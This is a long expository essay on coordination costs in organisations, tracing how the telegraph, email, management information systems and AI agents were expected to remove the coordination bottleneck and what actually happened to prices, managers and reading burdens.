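# Technologies Expected to Remove the Coordination Bottleneck, and What They Suggest About AI-Enabled Organisation

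## Coordination and why it limits what groups can do

Coordination is the work of fitting together what different people do. It takes time and money and introduces errors, and this coordination cost comes on top of the cost of the work itself. The cost is barely noticeable in a group of four, but in a group of five thousand it can determine what the group is able to attempt. Since the telegraph, people have expected new communication and computing tools to remove that limit, along with much of what exists to cope with it, such as layers of managers, large firms and formal organisations. Forecasts of this kind appeared in 1958 and 2026 about managers, and in 1987 and 1993 about firms.

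These expectations have sometimes conflicted. At the end of the 1980s, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management spent fourteen months studying sixteen major companies. Their paper, *IT in the 1990s*, describes what people then thought information technology would do to business. Some expected it to change roles and power inside the firm, and some expected shifting project teams to become the main form of work. Others thought firms would break up into specialists trading with each other, while a more technical camp expected the parts of each firm to become more integrated. The researchers thought all of these views were incomplete. They argued that the technology mattered because it gave managers a new way to handle interdependence, the fact that one person's work depends on another's.

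### Managing dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston's 1994 survey of computer science, economics and organisation theory, similarly defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". By this definition, two people need to coordinate if they are painting the same staircase, but not if they are painting separate houses.

Dependencies between jobs come in several kinds. Two jobs may need the same machine, the same money or the same person's time. They may have to happen together, as when several people attend a meeting, or they may be parts of a larger goal that somebody has to divide up sensibly. Very often, one job produces something that another uses. For example, an engineer planning how to manufacture a car part cannot start until the designer's drawing arrives. The drawing has to be on time, reach the right person and describe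 a part that a factory could make. People usually notice these dependencies only when they are handled badly, as when their plane waits on the runway because the airline cannot find it a gate.

### Orders, contracts and agreements

Suppose three workers in a machine shop all need the same machine. Malone and Crowston use this case to show how many arrangements can manage a single dependency. The workers can go in order of arrival, or each can have fixed hours. A manager can decide whenever two of them want the machine at once. They can also bid for it, with the highest bidder going first.

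Behind most such arrangements lies a manager's order, a price and contract, or a voluntary agreement. Each has its own running costs.

In a hierarchy, people report to managers who have the authority to give them orders. An order settles a matter quickly if the manager knows enough to give a good one. Much of the effort of coordinating this way goes into getting that knowledge to the manager.

When people coordinate through prices and contracts, nobody needs the whole picture, because buyers and sellers each look after their own side. But they still have to find each other, agree terms and enforce them, and economists call the cost of this a transaction cost. When a deal needs a lot of legal and accounting work, a firm may find it cheaper to do the job in-house by giving orders.

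When a group coordinates by voluntary agreement, nobody can compel anyone. The group talks until it reaches consensus, or it votes and relies on the losers to go along. Talking is slow, and members are tempted to leave the effort to others. The temptation is strongest in collective action, where people work towards a shared goal but can benefit without contributing, as when a neighbour skips the street clean-up and still gets a clean street.

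No way of organising a group is best in every situation. Malone and Crowston report mathematical models, built by Malone and Stephen Smith, that compared markets and hierarchies as ways of assigning tasks. Centralised schemes needed little coordination but were vulnerable when a processor failed. Decentralised markets coped well with failures but needed more messages. Hierarchies that gave each product its own staff also needed little coordination, but left some of that staff idle. The models omit motives and office politics, so they are only a guide to the trade-offs.

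### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

Two people make one pair, three make three and four make six. Each person in a group of n can pair with n−1 others, and multiplying by n counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n−1)/2. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs and five thousand make 12,497,500, so a group 100 times larger has about 10,000 times as many possible one-to-one conversations.

Much of the formula's fame comes from software. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1974) drew on his time managing IBM's OS/360, a very large operating system, to explain why big programming projects ran late. Managers who had fallen behind added people. Training the newcomers took experienced programmers off their work, and the team had to divide the task again. Each addition also raised the number of pairs. Programmers know the resulting rule, that adding people to a late software project makes it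 later, as Brooks's law.

The number of pairs in a group is an upper limit on the coordination it needs, reached only if every part of a task must be coordinated separately with every other part. Brooks's counter-example is harvesting wheat, where workers hardly need to communicate, so ten people can do in one month what one person does in ten. Coordination effort depends on the number of dependencies in the work, and headcount matters because it multiplies them.

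Brooks reprints figures that Joel Aron, an IBM manager, collected from nine large programming systems, and they suggest how large the effect can be in practice. Where the programmers and the parts of the system interacted very little, each person produced about 10,000 instructions a year. With some interaction the figure was 5,000, and with a lot of it 1,500. Part of that gap must come from the programs themselves, since a system whose parts interact heavily is also harder to write, and Brooks admits that he cannot separate cause from effect in similar data from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Still, coordination could account for a good deal of the sevenfold difference.

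Organisations make it unnecessary for most pairs of people to talk to each other, which Brooks regards as the purpose of organisation. People specialise, so they need to know less about each other's work, and they report to one manager instead of to everybody.

The saving can be calculated for an organisation with N front-line workers and M managers, each with s direct reports (the span of control). Everyone except the head has one boss, so there are N + M − 1 reporting lines. Each manager has s of them, so N + M − 1 = s × M, which gives M = (N − 1)/(s − 1). For 5,000 workers, the results are as follows.

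| | Span of 8 | Span of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, about | 714 | 263 |
| Layers of managers | 5 | 3 |
| Reporting lines, about | 5,713 | 5,262 |
| Steps from a front-line worker to the head | 5 | 3 |
| Steps between two workers in distant branches | 10 | 6 |

(With a span of 8, the layers run 625, 79, 10, 2 and 1. That makes 717 managers, a few more than the formula gives, because nobody can employ a fraction of a manager.)

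So a hierarchy replaces twelve and a half million possible channels with about one per person. But the company has to pay several hundred managers who make nothing themselves, and news from the front line has to pass through layers of them. If each step lost a tenth of the detail (an illustrative figure), 59% would reach the head of the company after five steps and 73% after three.

The reporting tree shows who has authority over whom, but the dependencies in the work do not follow it. Brooks calls the tree "a barely passable approximation" to the real network of communication. Companies fill the gaps with committees, task forces and staff groups, which take up further time that the table does not show.

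### Why wider spans look like the answer

Most of the difference between the table's two columns comes from the span, the number of people who report to each manager, which is why it attracts so much attention. If a company could move from a span of 8 to a span of 20, it would need about 450 fewer managers and two fewer layers, a change managers call flattening.

The span of control is limited largely by the manager's time. If a manager spends an entire forty-hour week on direct reports, eight people get five hours each and twenty get two. By this calculation, a tool that cuts the time per person from five hours to two would move the company from the left-hand column to the right-hand one. The same calculation can be used to sell almost any communication technology, since almost all of them save managers some time.

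The calculation assumes that the tool speeds up everything a manager does. Suppose instead that two of the five hours go on collecting and passing on reports, and three on settling disputes, making decisions and checking work. If a machine did all the reporting, the other three hours would remain. The span could then rise to 13, and the company would need four layers and about 417 managers. The saving is real but well short of what the buyer expected, and improving the reporting machine further would not increase it.

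### The parts of coordination

It helps, then, to take coordination apart. Imagine that a worker in a car plant notices that a brake hose cracks in cold weather.

Somebody has to hear about the problem with the hose, which requires passing messages. Forty other plants may have sent in complaints about the hose and other things, and a director will not read them all, so someone must summarise them in one short, accurate page. Then someone must decide whether to stop production, weighing a cost today against a risk that nobody can measure well. The supplier has to make a new hose, so the two companies must contract over the price, the delivery date and who pays for the old stock. The manufacturer must also get people to agree and contribute, because the department that chose the original hose has to give way, and mechanics at independent garages, who take no orders from the manufacturer, have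 to want to help. Finally, somebody must check that the new hose survives the winter.

These parts are difficult for different reasons. Messages were once expensive because of distance and copying, and wires and computers reduced those costs. Agreement is difficult because people want different things, and faster messages don't change what they want. Malone and Crowston make a related point by comparing people with computer programs. A programmer completely controls the incentives of a program module, but people's motives are complicated, and understanding them is usually part of coordinating them.

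Each new technology therefore raises the same question: which part of coordination did it make cheap, and which part did it leave?

On the OS/360 project, switching from paper to microfiche made documents cheaper to distribute but no faster to read. Every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which contained all the technical memoranda. Within six months, Brooks recalls, it was about five feet thick, and every programmer had to file some 150 changed pages by hand each day. Microfiche, sheets of film that hold many pages in miniature, saved a million dollars, even after the cost of a reader for each office, and cut the filing a hundredfold. But the tedium of filing paper had made programmers notice what had changed. Brooks preferred microfiche on balance, but thought it needed an accompanying paper summary of changes.

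Easier coordination can also lead people to do more of it. Malone and Crowston compare it with transport. People first used trains in place of horse-drawn carriages, then travelled more because travel was cheap, and eventually moved to distant suburbs that would have made no sense without trains and cars. If coordination follows the same pattern, the total resources spent on it need not fall, because an organisation may use what it saves to take on work that previously required too much coordination.

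### AI agents and agent swarms

The newest candidate for removing the bottleneck is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers a question, while an agent might search the web, write to a supplier and book the delivery. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its personal agents, which it calls dots, to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes uses such as noticing a price cut on a television the user recently bought and starting a refund request once the user approves. Another use, which is plainly coordination, is spotting a clash in the schedule of a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts.

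An agent swarm is a group of agents, from a few to thousands, working in parallel on one goal. Often one of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, about 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer check in the Lean proof language confirmed the result. According to OpenAI figures quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the run took about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and the check took another 17 hours.

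Ten thousand agents make 49,995,000 possible pairs. If each of those messages went to a single agent, fewer than 6 pairs in 100 can have exchanged one, though a message on a shared board would reach more agents. In July 2026, Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, compared the structure of its own swarm with the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist, and described organisations as settling into tiers of bounded units.

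Span of control also becomes a limit again when people supervise AI agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, the management scholar Tom Davenport (2026) argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and he wants governments to outlaw large swarms for that reason. The figure is his judgement, with no measurement behind it, but it is close to the span of 8 that gave the company its five layers.

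## Telegraph, telephone and email: making messages cheap

In August 1858 Queen Victoria and President James Buchanan exchanged greetings over the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Buchanan hoped it would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between the two nations. Enthusiasts had been saying for years that the telegraph annihilated time and space. The cable failed after three weeks, and a lasting one did not open until 28 July 1866.

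Fast messages did not prevent wars. Prussia and Austria had belonged to the same telegraph union since 1850, but they went to war a few weeks before the 1866 Atlantic cable opened. Slow messages sometimes helped keep the peace. In November 1861 a US warship took two Confederate envoys off a British mail steamer, and the United States and Britain came close to war. Dispatches took well over a week to cross the ocean, which gave both governments time to calm down.

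The *New York Evening Post* made a narrower forecast two days after the 1866 cable opened. It correctly predicted that the cable would "tend to equalize prices" and reduce uncertainty in trade with Europe.

### Cotton prices in two cities

Cotton made up more than half of US exports in the mid-nineteenth century. Merchants bought it in New York and shipped it to Liverpool to sell to the mills there, so they had to guess the Liverpool price when they bought. Their latest news from Liverpool came by steamship. *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (LSE Business Review, 2018) describes how the Liverpool price jumped on 30 September 1865 because the mills wanted more cotton. The New York market reacted on 9 October, when a ship brought the news.

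Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, treated the cable as a natural experiment because, after almost ten years of failed cables, nobody could have known in advance when one would work. She collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers for 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after. The average age of Liverpool news in New York fell from 10.0 days to 1.3. The average gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35%, from 2.56 to 1.65 pence a pound, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. Average shipments rose from about 460 bales a day to about 630.

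A before-and-after comparison could pick up other changes, such as the recovery of cotton farming after the American Civil War. So Steinwender also used accidental delays in the news. Before the cable, bad weather delayed some ships more than others, and afterwards the cable occasionally broke down. In both periods, the price gap was more erratic when the news was older, which is hard to explain by anything except the news. She estimates the gain from the telegraph at 8% of the value of American cotton exports, most of it from merchants sending cotton in the right weeks. Her data end a year after the cable opened, so they leave out slower effects such as the growth of futures trading.

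Cotton trading suited the telegraph unusually well because a price is only a few characters long and quick to read, and each merchant could act on it without anyone else's agreement. The telegraph also spread problems between markets. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices*, a study of nineteenth-century China, finds that the telegraph made extreme grain prices rarer and softened the effect of local bad weather. But connected regions became more sensitive to shocks in one another, and prices became less steady in places where they had been stable.

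### Managing from a distance

Managers use messages to find out what their subordinates are doing and to tell them what to do next. Railways were among the first businesses spread out enough to need such messages all day.

In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler describes the system that Daniel McCallum built in the 1850s as general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad. McCallum argued that a superintendent could look after a fifty-mile line in person and know nearly everyone who worked on it, but that nobody could do this on a line of five hundred miles. He blamed the higher cost per mile of long railways on the lack of a proper system. Under his system, staff along the line telegraphed the position of trains and the reasons for any delay every hour, and clerks entered the messages in tables. Head office used daily and monthly paper reports to compare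 divisions.

JoAnne Yates's *Control through Communication* (1989) follows a similar change at the Illinois Central Railroad, the brass manufacturer Scovill and the explosives maker Du Pont. Managers there came to run their companies through written orders going down and reports coming up. The telegraph was only part of the reason, as typewriters, carbon paper and vertical filing cabinets also made it easy to write a page, copy it and find it again. Ronald Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms, because they made it cheaper to manage work at a distance.

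Governments used the telegraph in much the same way with their own officials. In the 1830s an exchange of letters between London and India could take two years, so a governor often had to act first and explain later. After a cable reached Bombay in 1870, London could have a reply the same day. As orders became easier to send, London gradually made more of the decisions. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, complained of the "telegraphic demoralisation" of diplomats who had once acted for themselves.

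### The reader's time

Suppose a head office has thirty branches and each report takes ten minutes to read. If reports are expensive to write and send, the office might ask each branch for one a month, which makes 360 reports a year and takes 60 hours to read. Once reports become cheap, it might ask for one a week, which takes 260 hours, or one every working day, which takes 1,250 hours, more than half of one person's working year. Each request looks reasonable because one more report costs the branch so little. But the technology has cut only the cost of writing and sending, and each report still takes ten minutes to read.

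By the 1920s, Du Pont's executives were meeting in a chart room where graphs of each department's results hung from overhead tracks, so they could compare results without working through pages of figures.

The telephone used up attention differently, by interrupting whoever answered it. Senior managers relied on secretaries to protect them. Rowland Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* describes how secretaries acted as a human "firewall" for telephone calls and also typed, copied, distributed and filed every memo. By his figures, about 18 million Americans did clerical or secretarial work by 1984, roughly 18% of the workforce.

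Those clerks were part of the cost of messages, and personal computers eventually removed much of that cost. By 2023 secretaries and administrative assistants made up about 1.1% of American employees. This figure and the earlier one cover different groups of jobs, and Manthorpe notes that many administrators now have other titles, so the real fall is smaller than it looks. He argues that most secretarial work survived and spread to everyone else. Managers began typing their own letters and arranging their own meetings. They also lost the person who had decided which messages deserved their time.

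### Lotus Notes at a consulting firm

Email made it as easy to write to fifty people as to one. At the end of the 1980s, software companies began to offer groupware, which added shared databases and discussion forums so that colleagues could pool what they knew. Lotus Notes was the best-known product.

Orlikowski (1992), in *Learning from Notes*, studied the arrival of Notes in one office of a large consulting firm that she calls Alpha. Alpha's chief information officer had played with the software for a few days and decided it was "a breakthrough technology". He bought it for the whole firm and wanted to roll it out as fast as possible, without a pilot. Orlikowski carried out 91 interviews between February and June 1991, from before the office had the software through its first weeks of use.

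Staff took to email enthusiastically, but the consultants hardly used Notes to share expertise, partly because few people knew what it was for. Some had learned of the purchase from the *Wall Street Journal*, and one wondered whether Notes was a new version of 1-2-3, the Lotus spreadsheet. The training taught editing and browsing but little about working together, so people treated Notes as a personal tool.

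Better training would not have changed the consultants' incentives. Alpha had an "up or out" career path, in which people below the top rank of principal competed for a few promotions each year and left if they did not get one. They advanced by knowing things their colleagues did not. One of them said of sharing an area of expertise, "If I shared that with you you'd get the credit not me." Some also feared that a colleague in another city would rely on one of their notes that was wrong or out of date.

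Principals, who already had the top job, worried much less about sharing. Alpha's own technologists, who were not competing for promotion, used Notes to solve technical problems together. Everyone had the same software, so the reward system is a convincing explanation for the difference, but the evidence is narrow, covering one office and a few weeks of use. Orlikowski warned that habits might change with time.

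Alpha is also an early example of the burden of reading messages. The firm judged its consultants partly on the hours they billed, and no client would pay for time spent on the inbox. One consultant read his mail on the train home, so messages that were free for his colleagues to send took up his evenings.

Three decades later, email had become a large part of the job. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a field experiment in large firms, regular users of an AI assistant spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. This implies that they would otherwise have spent between eleven and twelve hours a week on it. Their time in meetings did not change.

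### Text that costs almost nothing to write

With email, the sender still had to write the message. AI removes most of that effort, and people use it for this purpose. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), an analysis of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, finds that writing and editing account for more than a fifth of its use.

In September 2025, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) named one result "workslop", meaning AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward, so the recipient has to sort it out. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers. According to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, 41% had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. The researchers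 estimated the cost at $186 a month per worker, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 41% who received workslop, not to all staff.

The researchers came from Stanford's Social Media Lab and from BetterUp, which sells coaching to companies. BetterUp advertises its platform after its summary of the results, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The cost estimates also rely on people's memory of how they spent their time and on self-reported pay. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that 18% of those who used AI at work admitted to sending workslop. In *Workslop*, a later preprint by the same group, 52.7% of 962 desk workers admitted sending at least some. These figures are too far apart to rely much on either.

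The preprint's estimate of the damage is more modest. About 38% of respondents had received workslop, and they lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, or 47 minutes a week. That is roughly a fifth of the weekly time that regular users of AI saved on email in the field experiment. The comparison is rough because it sets what people recalled against the observed behaviour of a different group of workers. It also counts only text that the reader recognised as bad, though good text takes time to read too. Still, workslop on this scale would reduce the gains from AI but not eliminate them.

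A survey inside Microsoft gives better evidence that the work moves to the reader. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 employees, about 990 of whom answered an open question about good and bad ways for colleagues to use AI on work that the respondent receives. Nearly two-thirds said that the sender should read and check the work first. One asked of colleagues who did not, "If they didn't take the time to read it, why should I?" Another 18.9% of answers described AI as moving work on to the recipient. The question did not mention that problem, so more people would probably have agreed if asked directly. Microsoft sells AI tools for offices, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the survey covers one company and did not measure the hours spent.

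Choudhuri and colleagues connect this to a point groupware researcher Jonathan Grudin made in 1994, that a shared tool can benefit one person by creating work for another who gets nothing from it.

Review delays can grow much faster than the number of documents sent for review. Suppose a reviewer works forty hours a week and needs half an hour per document, so she can handle 80 a week. In the standard formula for a single queue with irregular arrivals, a document spends an average of 1/(80 − n) weeks with her, where n is the number that arrive each week. If 60 arrive, the average is a twentieth of a week, or two working hours. If AI helps her colleagues send 76, it is a quarter of a week, or ten hours. With 27% more documents, each takes five times as long to come back on average. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models such workflows, adds two further problems. Fluent text makes poor work harder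 to spot, so each review takes longer, and mistakes that get past the reviewer return later as rework. An average saving per task, the usual measure of what AI is worth, can therefore overstate what the organisation gains.

### Who gets read

An overloaded reader has to skip some documents and accept others without checking them. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) uses a mathematical model of academic papers to work out which to skip and which to trust, and the same logic applies to memos.

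In the model, an author's reputation is the probability that a paper of theirs is right. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or use it without checking. Checking is better than ignoring if the author is reasonably likely to be right, and better than trusting if there is a fair chance of a damaging mistake, so readers check papers by authors with middling reputations. When writing becomes easier, everyone writes more but readers have no more time, so they give up more from other papers each time they check one.

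The table uses Kuhle's example values, in which a wrong paper does twice as much harm as a right one does good. The cost of checking is a fraction of the benefit of using a right paper.

| Cost of checking | Readers ignore authors below | Readers check authors between | Readers trust authors above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% and 95% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% and 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% and 70% | 70% |
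| 0.67 or more | 67% | nobody | 67% |

In Kuhle's model, as writing becomes free, the share of papers that anyone checks falls towards zero, and readers judge a paper only by its author's name. In an office, this would mean that people ignore a new recruit's memo and accept a director's without question. Kuhle offers no data to support this prediction, and the model leaves out remedies available to offices, such as a manager telling people to write less.

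The process can also reverse. If AI reduces the time needed to check a paper by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write one, readers check papers by a wider group of authors, once again including unknown ones.

### When AI does the reading

But AI can also read messages, and there is some evidence that this saves time. Besides the hours saved in the field experiment, *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a Microsoft survey in which 64% of users of its Copilot assistant said they spent less time processing email. Neither result shows whether those readers missed anything important.

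Kuhle's model suggests when a summary is safe to rely on. Suppose a share s of the documents on some question repeat one AI's answer, and people wrote the rest independently, each with a probability q of being right. If the AI is wrong, the share of documents that are correct is q × (1 − s). A summary that reports the majority view is then right only if this share is more than half, so s has to stay below 1 − 1/(2q). If independent authors are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. As long as s is below the limit, a summary of many documents is more reliable than any one of them. If s is above it and the AI is wrong, everybody who asks gets the AI's mistake.

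Letting AI decide which documents to include makes this worse. If it rejects half of the documents that contradict its answer, the limit drops to about 17%, because the rejected documents could have corrected it.

Using a different AI for the reading might not help much. Kuhle cites work by Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

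The brake hose complaints from the forty car plants are useful to head office because people at each plant inspected their own hoses. If one AI assistant drafts most of the reports and fills the gaps with the same plausible cause, a summary of all forty may contain little more than the assistant's guess, and somebody then has to go back to the plants and ask. One of the Microsoft employees met a smaller version of this problem when a colleague used AI to summarise a document the employee had written, then asked the employee whether the summary was correct.

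## Computers, AI and the middle manager

Long before software could condense forty reports into one page, large companies had people who did it. Many of them were middle managers, who report to other managers and supervise people below them. In 1958 two American professors predicted that machines would take over much of the middle manager's job. Other writers have repeated the prediction several times since, most recently about AI.

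### The forecast of 1958

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler of the University of Chicago's business school used the term "information technology" in their *Harvard Business Review* article "Management in the 1980's" for the combination of computers, simulation programs and operations research (the use of mathematics in business decisions such as how much stock to hold). They expected it to reshape large companies within about thirty years.

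Leavitt and Whisler predicted that top managers would do more of the creative work and take back decisions that companies had recently delegated to their divisions. Technical experts would join them near the top and design the systems that made everyday decisions. Middle managers would become much less common because computers would make their decisions for them. Most of those who stayed would move down into routine jobs, while a few would move up into the top group. Clerks and first-line supervisors would still fill the bottom. Leavitt and Whisler compared the resulting shape to a football balanced on a pyramid. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, compare it to an hourglass.

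The forecast was that computers could make a middle manager's decisions, and that they could carry information between the top and bottom of an organisation, so that executives no longer needed anyone in between. Most later versions have relied on the second claim.

### The total system

Office specialists known as systems men read the forecast eagerly. Thomas Haigh's 2001 history describes them as staff experts in large American companies who wanted to advise top executives but mostly designed forms. In their association's 1959 survey of members in 1,100 companies, about 80% of departments looked after procedure manuals, forms and clerical routines, and fewer than a third supervised five or more people. Top management was interested in computers, but accountants and punch-card supervisors usually ran them. If the systems men could present computers as a source of information for executives,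 they could argue for control of them.

In 1959 a consultant named Charles Stein described what he called an "integrated management information system", or MIS, a single computer system that would meet the information needs of managers at every level. Its mathematical models would show immediately how any department's decision affected the whole company's profits. This was supposed to end office politics. Within two years John Haslett of Shell claimed that his company was close to having a "totally integrated" MIS.

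James Gallagher, a McKinsey consultant who wrote the first book on the subject in 1961, was more cautious than Leavitt and Whisler. He did not expect a computer to run a business in the foreseeable future, but he thought a system that kept all of a firm's managers completely informed was "perfectly possible of achievement". Computer makers liked the idea because it would sell terminals, disk drives and their newest machines. Claims about the benefits were also hard to disprove. The head of management information systems (MIS) at General Electric argued that if cost savings could justify a system, it was not really an MIS.

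Haigh found no record of any major company completing a fully integrated system in the 1960s or 1970s. Companies used the name for whatever systems they had. RCA, which sold computers, used it for a program that tracked spare parts and periodically printed accounting reports. In 1966 the consulting firm Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers, all of which were working on objectives for a total system. None seriously aimed to connect its existing programs in the near term, and none planned to put a terminal in the boardroom.

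The designers had planned to start with the president and work down, asking each manager what information the job required. Managers turned out to be bad at answering, and a system built from their answers would have taken years to deliver, by which time the answers would have changed. The programs also shared files, so a small change to one program's file format could stop all the others. The computers of the time were also far too weak. John Dearden, an expert on financial controls, doubted that better machines would help, because he thought the information needs of finance, marketing and logistics had too little in common for one system to serve them all.

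### Too much information

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967), an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that managers suffered more from a surplus of irrelevant information than from a lack of relevant information. Designers of management information systems (MIS) had assumed the lack was the problem. Ackoff received an average of 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading a week, and he had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages passed from desk to desk. He thought a useful system would filter and condense information, but found that the MIS literature hardly mentioned either.

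Ackoff had some evidence that condensing was possible. He and his colleagues took four good research articles and four poor ones, and had experienced writers cut each to two-thirds and to one-third of its length and write a short abstract. Graduate students then took exams written by the articles' authors. Students who read a good article cut to one-third did as well as those who read the full version, and only those given the abstract did worse. With the poor articles, the students who read only the abstract did best. Ackoff admitted that the sample was too small for general conclusions.

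Asking managers what they wanted would not solve the problem either, because a manager who does not understand what drives the results will ask for everything. Marketing managers at one oil company listed almost seventy variables that they thought affected sales at a new service station. Researchers added more and ended up with a formula that used about thirty-five. Another team predicted sales better with a single variable, the flow of traffic past the site.

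Ackoff's most damaging example is a department store where better communication made things worse. The store judged its pricing department by gross sales and its buying department by how quickly stock sold. The pricing manager lost nothing if goods were left over, so he asked for the largest quantity he could hope to sell. The buyer knew this and planned to order only what would probably sell. When the pricing manager found out, he raised the price to suit the smaller quantity. The buyer expected to sell less at the higher price, so he planned an even smaller order. If this had continued, the store would have bought and sold nothing. The store responded by forbidding the two departments to tell each other their plans. Ackoff says he has caricatured the case, but the logic holds wherever two units have conflicting targets. Each can use what it learns about the other to protect its own numbers,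 and only someone with authority over both can change the targets.

Ackoff also warned against systems that managers could use but not question. One company's division had bought about $2 million of equipment to control its stock and wanted permission to replace it with something several times as expensive. Ackoff plotted the history of some thirty parts by hand and found that for more than half of them the program had confused the maximum stock level with the reorder level. The system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The managers could have questioned it in the same simple way, but they felt incompetent to judge a computer.

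Haigh notes that in the 1990s companies built much of what the systems men had imagined, under names such as enterprise resource planning, which joins a company's finance, personnel, sales and logistics in one software package. If middle managers had kept their jobs only because the technology didn't work, their numbers should have fallen from then on.

### What happened when companies bought computers

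By the early 1990s researchers had spent three decades studying how computers affect middle management. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more. Eight of the sixteen looked directly at the number of managers or levels of management.

| Direction | What the researchers studied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Interviews with office staff at many levels, 1960 | Computers merged middle managers' jobs and cut their numbers substantially |
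| Fewer | Interviews in 19 insurance companies, 1970 | Fewer levels of managers |
| Fewer | Two merging personnel divisions that used computer conferencing, 1986 | Fewer middle managers in charge of staff, more specialists higher up, same total headcount |
| Fewer | Statistics on US industries, 1975 to 1985 | Industries that invested more in computing employed fewer managers and more sales workers |
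| More | A shoe manufacturer before and after computers, 1964 | Clerical staff fell by 17% and managers rose by more than 22% |
| More | 254 city, county and state governments, 1968 | More levels, though first-line supervisors had wider spans |
| More | 110 New Jersey manufacturers, 1976 | More levels, more managers and narrower spans |
| More | 38 small manufacturers, 1977 | More levels and more departments |

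Whisler, who co-wrote the 1958 forecast, carried out the study of insurance companies himself. Insurance suited his prediction well because much of its office work was routine processing. The opposite happened at Lee's shoe manufacturer, where computers took over clerical tasks in planning and merchandising, but the company then employed more people to manage the work that remained.

The other eight studies looked at authority or at how managers spent their time. Klatzky found that computers freed lower managers in 53 state employment agencies from routine work. Their bosses then passed some of their own tasks down to them, and the next level up did the same. Shaul interviewed managers in eight companies from different industries and found that they spent less time on control and more on planning, staffing and directing. In both studies, the time computers saved went to other management work.

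Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought the studies that found an increase in middle managers were stronger, because they covered more sectors and most were more systematic. They thought computers had probably added middle managers on balance but drew no firm conclusion, partly because hardly any of the researchers had defined a middle manager. The term might cover both a shop-floor supervisor and someone just below the top executives, though computers would affect them very differently.

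### Who controlled the computer

Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that the effect of computers on middle management depends on who chooses the computers and who makes the company's other decisions, so looking for an average effect is a mistake. Executives who control computing tend to use it to replace middle managers, partly to save money and partly because middle managers can withhold or distort the information they pass up. Middle managers who control computing tend to use it to expand their units, since their pay and status depend on unit size. Who makes the other decisions affects how easily computers can replace middle managers. When executives make them, middle managers mostly do routine reporting, which is easy to automate.

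| | Executives control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Executives make most other decisions | Clear fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| Middle managers make many decisions themselves | Small fall | Clear rise |

They tested the idea at a natural gas distributor they call Energy Inc., which they chose because its executives controlled both computing and other decisions. The government deregulated the gas industry in 1986, rivals entered the market and profits fell. Executives responded by giving department heads wider spans of control and software to help them cope. One system gave the head of operations direct access to manufacturing data that the appliance section's middle managers had handled, and two years later the company laid those managers off. Between 1988 and 1991 the number of middle managers fell from 173 to 155 while total staff rose from 1,318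 to 1,397, so the number of employees per middle manager rose from 7.6 to 9.0.

But most of the software that later helped to replace middle managers was already running before deregulation, and executives had not used it to cut anyone. Losing a protected market led executives to want the cuts that computers had made possible.

A single company chosen to fit one cell of the table provides little evidence about the other three. Pinsonneault and Kraemer's *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) was a better test, based on a survey of 155 city governments. Computing was associated with fewer middle managers where top managers made the decisions and with more where authority was spread out. The survey does not establish what caused what, and city governments do not face competitors as Energy Inc. did. Still, the pattern explains why researchers studying insurers and shoemakers could reach opposite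 conclusions.

### Counting managers

The 1958 forecast was about companies in general, so the number of middle managers across all companies matters too. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled that experts in the 1950s had expected middle management to disappear by 1980. Instead it boomed for the next twenty years, and Drucker wrote that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely".

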